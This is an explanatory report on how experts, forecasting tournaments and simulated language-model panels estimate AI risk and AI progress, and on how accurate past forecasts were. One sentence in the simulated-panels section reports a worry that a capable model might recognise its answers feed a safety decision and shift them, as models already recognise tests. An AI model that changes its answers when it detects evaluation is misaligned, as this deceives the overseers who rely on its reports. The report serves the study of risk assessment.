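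Misreading is a serious problem when experts are asked about something as vague as human-level AI. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those invited. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but the chance that machines could fully automate every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and a minister could have received either one as the experts' view.

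### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts revise their estimates over several rounds. A facilitator sends everyone the same briefing, and each expert privately returns estimates with written reasons. The facilitator then circulates a summary of the numbers and arguments without names, so a junior researcher's reason for an unusual answer gets the same hearing as a famous professor's. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) write in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study usually takes three to four months and that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

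Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three. The researchers divided AI risk into 24 areas, from loss of privacy to weapons. In each area they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new measures against AI risk, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

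Without new measures, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. It was highest for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%. With pragmatic measures, five areas stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

These figures are alarming partly because of how catastrophe was defined. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did damage on a similar scale to, say, democratic institutions. A minister who hears "a 21% chance of catastrophe" will probably think of deaths, although an expert may have been thinking of financial losses. The researchers originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament forecasters, whose definition required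 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030.

Readers also cannot combine the areas' probabilities into one overall probability. If 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But the researchers did not ask for a joint probability and warn against inferring one, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The areas also overlap, since an AI that helps to make a bioweapon fits both of the top two. One extra question about the chance of any catastrophe would have been an easy way to check whether the experts believed their own estimates.

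The estimate also depends on who answered. The researchers could track 826 invitations, and 163 of them (20%) led to a completed survey. Other participants came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. If the people who didn't respond to the invitation would have put catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 5% on average, compared with 21.5% for those who did, the average over everyone invited would be about 8%. Nobody knows what they would have said, but the estimate's 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, doesn't cover this possibility because it reflects only the variation among people who answered.

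Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or policy institute, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Neither qualification shows that a person can estimate probabilities. Because the experts rated only their own areas, each estimate comes from between 34 and 163 people, who may be the ones most worried about that area.

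Some questions still had problems after several rounds. One of the 24 areas was harm to AI systems themselves, but the scale of harm covered only people and institutions. Experts disagreed about what they were rating as a result, so the researchers left the area out of their charts. They also kept the description of pragmatic measures very short to avoid influencing the experts, which meant each expert could imagine a different set of policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore not an estimate of any particular policy's effect.

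### The IDEA protocol

Experts in a Delphi study normally do not speak to each other, but the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) lets them. Each expert first investigates the question and answers it alone. The group discusses the answers with a facilitator, which often reveals that people understood the question differently or know different facts. Each expert then makes a new private estimate, and the analysts aggregate these estimates without requiring the group to agree.

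For each quantity, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. This is meant to reduce overconfidence, since experts have to consider how far off they might be and rate their confidence in their own range instead of trying to match a fixed 90% confidence level.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate the inputs to models of AI-assisted crime. The models calculate yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. With invented figures, 100 gangs that each try 20 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raises each of the four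 factors by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to about $250 million, and small errors in the estimates multiply in the same way.

Nobody has good data on how much AI raises any of these factors, so the experts estimate what the attackers' chance of success would be if a given task were the hardest hacking task an AI could solve. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and their estimates form a curve. When a new AI model is released, analysts can use its test results to read an estimate off the curve without reconvening the panel. This keeps the assessment current, provided that skill at the test tasks reflects skill at real attacks.

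Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They used a panel of human experts for only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. For the other eight models, the team had a language model play five different security specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

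Some of the human answers were odd too. One expert's estimate for criminals with AI was a third of the figure for criminals without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. In the model that human and simulated panels both estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk implied by the human panel's estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large.

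According to Murray and colleagues, the AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data, which excluded rare, very expensive attacks. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The human panel's estimates were much higher, so the eight simulated models may understate the risk.

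### How to pool the answers

In the last step of IDEA, aggregation, the choice of how to combine estimates can matter more than the number of experts. Suppose three experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 10% and 50%. The simple average is 20% and the median is 10%. Analysts can also take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives about 0.104, which converts back to a probability of about 9%. The table also shows the results if the most sceptical expert says 0.01% instead of 1%.

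| Pooling rule | 1%, 10%, 50% | 0.01%, 10%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9% | 2% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |

The simple average suits someone who thinks one of the three experts is right but has no idea which, and in that case it gives the correct expected loss. It barely changes if the sceptic's estimate moves from unlikely to nearly impossible. The geometric mean of odds does change, but one expert who carelessly writes a tiny number can drag the result down, and an answer of exactly zero makes it zero. The median is little affected by careless answers at either end, but it ignores how far apart the experts are. None of the three rules suits every purpose, so an adviser who receives a pooled "9%" should ask for the individual estimates.

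Saeri and colleagues reported averages. If they had used medians, fewer than 18 areas would probably have been above 10%, because a few high answers pull up an average of mostly small probabilities. The researchers have published their data, so others can check this.

In the cybercrime models, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each expert counts equally, as in a simple average, but each expert's answers stay together. An expert who thinks AI helps criminals a great deal will tend to give high values for every factor, and mixing values from different experts would hide how bad that expert thinks things could get.

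### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke designed the classical model to give more weight to experts who show that they can judge their own uncertainty. Analysts mix the questions they care about with seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn. For each question, experts give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

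These values create four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often things happen, the true answers should fall into the intervals in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Call the shares that actually fall into them *s*. The distance between the two is

I(*s*, *p*) = the sum over the four intervals of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*),

which is zero when they match exactly. With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2*N* · I(*s*, *p*). Roughly speaking, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

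For example, an expert who answers 20 seed questions might have shares of (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). Twelve of the 20 true answers then lie outside the expert's ranges, when only two should. I is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.4 × ln 0.444, or about 0.75. The statistic is 40 × 0.75 = 30, and the score is about one in a million. The table compares this expert with four others.

| True answers in each interval, out of 20 | I(*s*, *p*) | 2*N* · I | Calibration score |
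|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.11 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.31 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.000001 |

The expert in the third row gave ranges wide enough to contain every true answer, and was penalised relatively little for it. The information score penalises wide ranges. For each seed question, the analysts take the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% on each side. They then add up *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) over the four intervals, where *r* is the fraction of the range that the interval takes up, and average the result over all the seed questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

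An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analysts score the combined forecast as if it came from another expert, and choose the cut-off that gives it the best score. If the expert in the bottom row always gave the narrow range and the one in the second row always gave the wide range, the cautious expert would get nearly 60,000 times the weight of the other, even without a cut-off. Information scores differ by small factors, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or millions. An expert therefore gains almost no weight by appearing confident.

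Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* (2018) reviewed 33 uses of the model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, the weighted combinations of their judgements were more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that an earlier comparison judged the weights by the model's own formula, on the same seed questions used to set them. Cooke and others have since tested the weights on seed questions they had held back, which answers part of the objection.

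The score also depends heavily on the number of questions. With ten questions instead of 20, the shares in the bottom row would score about 0.002, over a thousand times higher. More questions give a better estimate of an expert's skill, but they take time, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out, and AI experts are already reluctant to give their time.

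### Few test questions for AI

Good seed questions resemble the real ones. The World Health Organization used the classical model to estimate what share of certain diseases comes from food. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is not yet known but soon will be. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator wrote seed questions about past food prices, which closely resemble questions about future ones.

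Catastrophic AI risk has no record of past outcomes against which to check experts' judgement. Analysts could instead test experts with seed questions, whose answers are known or soon will be, such as next quarter's benchmark scores or the number of AI incidents that companies will report. But someone who predicts benchmarks well may know nothing about how terrorists acquire pathogens, and a biosecurity specialist may predict benchmarks badly. The answers to questions about AI also tend to be correlated. One unexpectedly strong model can raise five benchmark scores at once, so an expert who failed to foresee it would be marked wrong five times for a single mistake. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) offers a correction for seed questions that depend on one another, but not for irrelevant ones.

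Murray and colleagues propose registering their predictions before researchers run controlled experiments on how much AI helps people carry out cyber tasks. These experiments look like the most promising source of test questions because they measure something close to the inputs to the risk models. But no experiment can cover the most skilled state hackers, or AI systems that do not exist yet.

### The forecasting tournament

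Forecasting tournaments test experts over months or years, whereas Cooke's model tests them in a single study. The organisers write questions with a deadline and exact rules for deciding the answer. Participants give probabilities, often discuss them, and update them as news arrives. After the deadline the organisers score everyone, commonly with the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

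The Brier score, where lower is better, gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is *q* and reports *x* expects a score of *q*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *q*)*x*², which is lowest when *x* = *q*. Organisers use scores from many questions to identify superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy, and can give their forecasts more weight in the pooled result.

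A tournament needs many questions that resolve soon, so it works much better for next year's benchmark results than for a catastrophe in 2040. Its winners have shown that they are good at forecasting in general, but that skill may not carry over to questions such as how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the unresolved problems from a workshop of 22 specialists. Participants considered human domain experts the most valid source, but thought that very few people know both a dangerous field and how AI works in practice. The overlap is probably larger for cybersecurity than for biology. Combining forecasters with domain experts is a sensible compromise, and the cybercrime study did so by having superforecasters run the experts' discussion.

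### Simulated panels

Because experts are scarce, researchers have tried using language models as panellists. Lorenz and Fritz ran the whole Delphi procedure with models. They gave each of five copies of one model a different professional background, such as malware analyst or threat intelligence officer, and had another copy summarise their arguments between rounds.

Nobody can observe the true probability of most attacks, so the researchers tested the panels on hacking benchmarks, where they could check the answers. They gave the panels the success rates of various AI agents, with one missing, and asked them to estimate it. With two leading models of 2025, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 over three benchmarks. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for an average of the other agents' rates. This is impressive, but filling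 a gap in a table of scores is easier than estimating how often criminals will succeed. The panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

Agreement with a human panel is a weak test of a simulated panel, because human panels can differ widely from each other. On one set of questions about AI and malware, two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average. A simulated panel came within 5 points of one of them, closer than the other human panel did.

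In another comparison the simulated experts gave strangely low figures for ransom payments. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. The question asked for the size of a payment once a victim pays, but the panellists' written reasoning showed that four of the five had multiplied the two figures. After the researchers reworded the question, one panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Repeating the exercise with a human panel might have taken months. The researchers also reran a 2019 study of melting ice sheets with newer observations added, which lowered one model's estimates by 11% to 28%. The best argument for simulated panels is that they are easy to rerun, because evidence about AI goes out of date quickly.

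However, five copies of one model should not be counted as five experts. After the discussion rounds, copies with different backgrounds differed by only 0.5 points on average, while two different models with the same background differed by 4.4. An analyst who wants variety should therefore use several models and treat a narrow spread within one panel as a weak sign of certainty.

Jackson and colleagues worry about circularity, since the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A capable model might recognise that its answers will influence a safety decision, much as models already recognise tests, and change its answers as a result. Ministers may also be unwilling to defend a decision that rests on a simulated expert. It is safer to run a simulated panel before the human one, because it can expose ambiguous questions while they are still easy to rewrite.

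## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasters made dated, numerical predictions about AI in 2022 and again around the start of 2025, and some of these can now be scored. The 2022 forecasts mostly underestimated progress. The 2025 forecasts were more accurate, although a few of the boldest overestimated it. There is much less evidence on the accuracy of forecasts about money and jobs than on that of forecasts about test scores.

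### Scoring one forecast

In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a group of subject experts gave it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier score measures a forecast's squared error, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

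The Brier score makes the two groups look closer than they were, since the experts thought gold nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did. Another common rule, the logarithmic score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The superforecasters score 3.8 on that scale and the experts 2.5, and anyone who had said 0% would score infinity. The choice of rule matters most for rare disasters. If a catastrophe happens, forecasters who said 2% and 0.02% get nearly the same Brier score (0.96 and 1.00), though a government would prepare very differently for the two probabilities.

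A single bad score proves little, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Over many questions, the average Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose one of ten events happens. A forecaster who gave each of them 10% had no idea which one it would be, but was perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. A forecaster who gave 70% to the right event and 5% to each of the others scores about 0.01. For comparison, *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives pooled scores from earlier tournaments of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for ordinary forecasters.

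### The tournament of 2022

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. The tournament's 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked in teams and earned money for accuracy and for persuading others. The overall figures below are from the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI figures are from a summary Hadshar wrote with the Institute. All are medians.

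| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Such a catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered the last two questions, compared with 88 superforecasters. The groups differed more on AI than on any other subject. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

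After the tournament, the organisers tested whether the experts were more worried because they expected advanced AI sooner. They asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if human-level AI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement must have been about what such AI would do.

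Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the Institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. In both groups, those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. This may be weak evidence for the lower estimates because, as Hadshar points out, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

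The experts were an unusual sample too. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the full report that a reader quotes in a comment on the Institute's announcement. Another reader pointed out that in a parallel survey of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the Institute asked for odds instead of a percentage. A member of the Institute's staff replied that the size of the effect was surprising, but expected it to be smaller for people used to probabilities. Unless it is very much smaller for them, a figure like 0.38% can't be taken at face value.

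### What the first 38 answers showed

Some of the tournament's questions were about the next two or three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. Four were about AI tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, the 57-subject exam; and QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages of text.

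| Result that occurred | Superforecasters had given it | Experts had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by a much wider margin. Because the same few models raised all the scores, the four misses are closer to one large failure than to four separate ones.

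Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts had also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were more hopeful than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. A minister who consults AI specialists probably gets some real knowledge and some enthusiasm, and these results don't show how much of each.

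Across all the resolved questions, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, with 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but their individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but was not enough to beat the trend rule.

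The Institute also found correlations close to zero between how well people did on the 38 questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. It had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to believe, but an adviser cannot choose between a 0.38% and a 3% chance of extinction by checking who was right about MMLU. More questions fall due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

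### Moving dates for human-level AI

Katja Grace's team surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 about when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second. The date for automating every occupation moved further, from 2164 to 2116. Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), still listed the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. A planner who relies on that survey is using opinions from before the first reasoning models.

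A shift of 13 years in one year is not necessarily a sign of poor forecasting, because ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and forecasters ought to respond to news. A run of revisions in the same direction is a better sign of a problem, because nobody could predict the direction of the next revision if forecasters already used all the evidence they had. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, and that estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus went from 50 years away to five. This suggests that forecasters keep responding too little to each surprise, though individuals sometimes move their dates later.

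The wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as a year of news did, and so can the choice of respondents. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest gave nearly the same definition to 421 volunteers, many of them junior AI professionals, and half expected such machines by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected them earlier predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected them later. This matches the Institute's finding that accuracy on short-term questions doesn't settle long-term disagreements.

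### Measuring AI in hours of human work

Since extending a trend did so well in the tournament, advisers have good reason to look at trends in AI. The one they cite most is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred software tasks and records how long each takes. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

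chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The curve also shows how much the 50% standard matters. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a *b* of about 0.8, and extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. That estimate is only rough, because METR declines to publish a 99% figure, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. Even so, the two-hour figure is a poor guide for a hospital that wants software to work 99 times in 100.

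The measure leaves out a lot besides reliability:

- Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers.
- The people METR timed came to each task fresh, like a new contractor. Somebody who knows the project would be faster, so a "two-hour" task may be an hour's work for the person whose job is in question.
- METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.
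- A time horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent works for two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success differs from one task to another. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

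### Three doubling times

Official reports give different doubling times for the horizon. GO-Science gave seven months in one place and elsewhere gave two measurements that imply three months. The UN panel gave four to seven months. The last column below shows what a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would grow to by that December at each rate.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | December 2026 |
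|---|---|---|
| 7 months | A line through models from 2019 to early 2025 | 32 hours |
| 4 months | A line through models since 2023 | 68 hours |
| 3 months | GO-Science's two endpoints, 4 minutes and 12 hours | 121 hours |

Most of the difference comes from the years included, since progress sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The upper figure in the UN panel's range therefore describes the whole period and the lower one recent years, so the range isn't a margin of error around one rate. A forecaster has to choose which rate to extend.

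The three-month figure is the least reliable because it uses only the first and last points. The last point, 12 hours, had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and using the lower or upper end instead changes the doubling time to 3.6 or 2.3 months. The first point, 4 minutes, falls in a range where gains are easier to make. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

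METR has also changed how it measures time horizons. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated 14 models. About a month later, it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans matter less to an adviser who wants the growth rate of AI time horizons than to one who wants the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for these errors and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR misjudged every task by the same factor, all the horizons would shift together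 and the growth rate would stay the same. The rate would change only if the error grew with task length, for example because METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this possibility.

### How the extrapolations of 2025 fared

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) projected that AI would carry out month-long projects on its own by the end of the decade if the trend of the previous six years continued. That trend is easiest to test over a short period. GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was 2.3 hours. Doubling every seven months, the old rate, would have raised the horizon to about 4 hours six months later, and Greenblatt's faster rate would have raised it to nearly 6. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. METR had revised its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough,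 but the old trend was clearly too slow and Greenblatt's probably was too.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, also underestimated progress, and her forecast proved too low in under two months. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The old trend implied a little under 20. After Opus 4.6 arrived, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she now expected over 100 hours. The new forecast is hard to check because METR has too few tasks long enough to measure such horizons. By May it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

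Cotra doubts that the scale means much beyond a few weeks of work. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, but any team splits a year-long project into pieces, so an AI that reliably manages 80-hour tasks might manage much longer ones by delegating to copies of itself. If she is right, forecasts based on the chart for "year-long" tasks are about something that hardly exists. The forecast dates also vary a great deal. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, extended the seven-month doubling trend to year-long tasks in 2031. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a four-month doubling time reaches year-long tasks in the summer of 2028.

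METR published a new version of its chart in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. Models did worse on a task that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

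Some forecasts made in 2025 were too high. Greenblatt thought a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 was a reasonable possibility, more than three times what GPT-5 reached. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI soon takes over AI research, was further off at first. Commenters in tdo's thread noted that its curve showed 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, while the best model in August managed 25 minutes. It also forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, by the end of August, but the best score was about 75%.

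### Too low on capabilities, too high on the economy?

Many people who follow AI believe that forecasters underestimate what models can do and overestimate how quickly this changes the economy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, has said roughly that models become impressive as fast as people who expect human-level AI soon predict, but become useful only as fast as people who expect it late predict. AI Digest's survey for 2025 is the best available test of this belief because it asked about both capabilities and economic effects.

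| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
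| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The claim that forecasters underestimate AI is only half right for these capability forecasts. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. These volunteers expected rapid progress, and it came at about the speed they expected, whereas the superforecasters of 2022 had expected less progress than occurred. The claim therefore seems to describe cautious generalists better than people who study the trend.

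The volunteers forecast AI risks less accurately than test scores. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, 65% for the same step on autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. The volunteers' average Brier score on these questions was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had said 50% each time. Many of them had doubted that models would give novices real help in making such weapons. Three questions are a small sample, but security ministers need this kind of forecast most.

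Revenue growth contradicts the second half of the claim. Revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, while many forecasters had assumed it would grow two or three times. These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI, and they still guessed barely half the true figure. But customers may be paying for tools that have not yet changed how much they produce.

Evidence from inside the AI companies gives more support to the claim that forecasts have been too high. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's, and *AI 2027* is over 100 times too high for both. Some of that gap may come from Naam's method, because he estimated METR horizons from a different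 index instead of using measured ones. One would still expect a large gap, because METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

Yet two weeks earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had put real-world progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. His evidence was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Both could be right, since Naam looks at how long a task AI can finish in a real office and Mowshowitz at how fast the next model improves. A company can speed up its research by having AI do many short tasks that people string together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train on it. Nobody has yet shown that forecasters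 can extend those trends to teaching or management.

Very few forecasts of AI's effect on growth or employment have come due, so their accuracy remains mostly untested. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts every month, which will show whether the same people change their minds. Grace's surveys cannot show this cleanly because they use a new sample each time. Ezra Karger, who led the write-up of the 2022 tournament, published a study with others in 2026 on forecasting AI's economic effects, but it is too recent to score. The tournament's questions about employment in rich countries and the share of American output that comes from software and information services come due in 2030.

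## What can advisers offer when no probability can be trusted?

Advisers cannot use forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose long-term estimate of AI risk to believe, but ministers still have to decide whether to hire inspectors or draft a bill. Analysts, many of them at the RAND Corporation, have developed methods for such cases, which involve starting with the options and then working out which probabilities would change the choice.

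### Running the analysis backwards

In the usual approach, analysts estimate how likely each future is and recommend the option with the best expected result. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, proposed robust decision making instead. A robust option does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures, and by the standards of people who want different things. They measure this with regret, which in terms of cost is

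regret = cost of the option in a given future − cost of the best option in that future.

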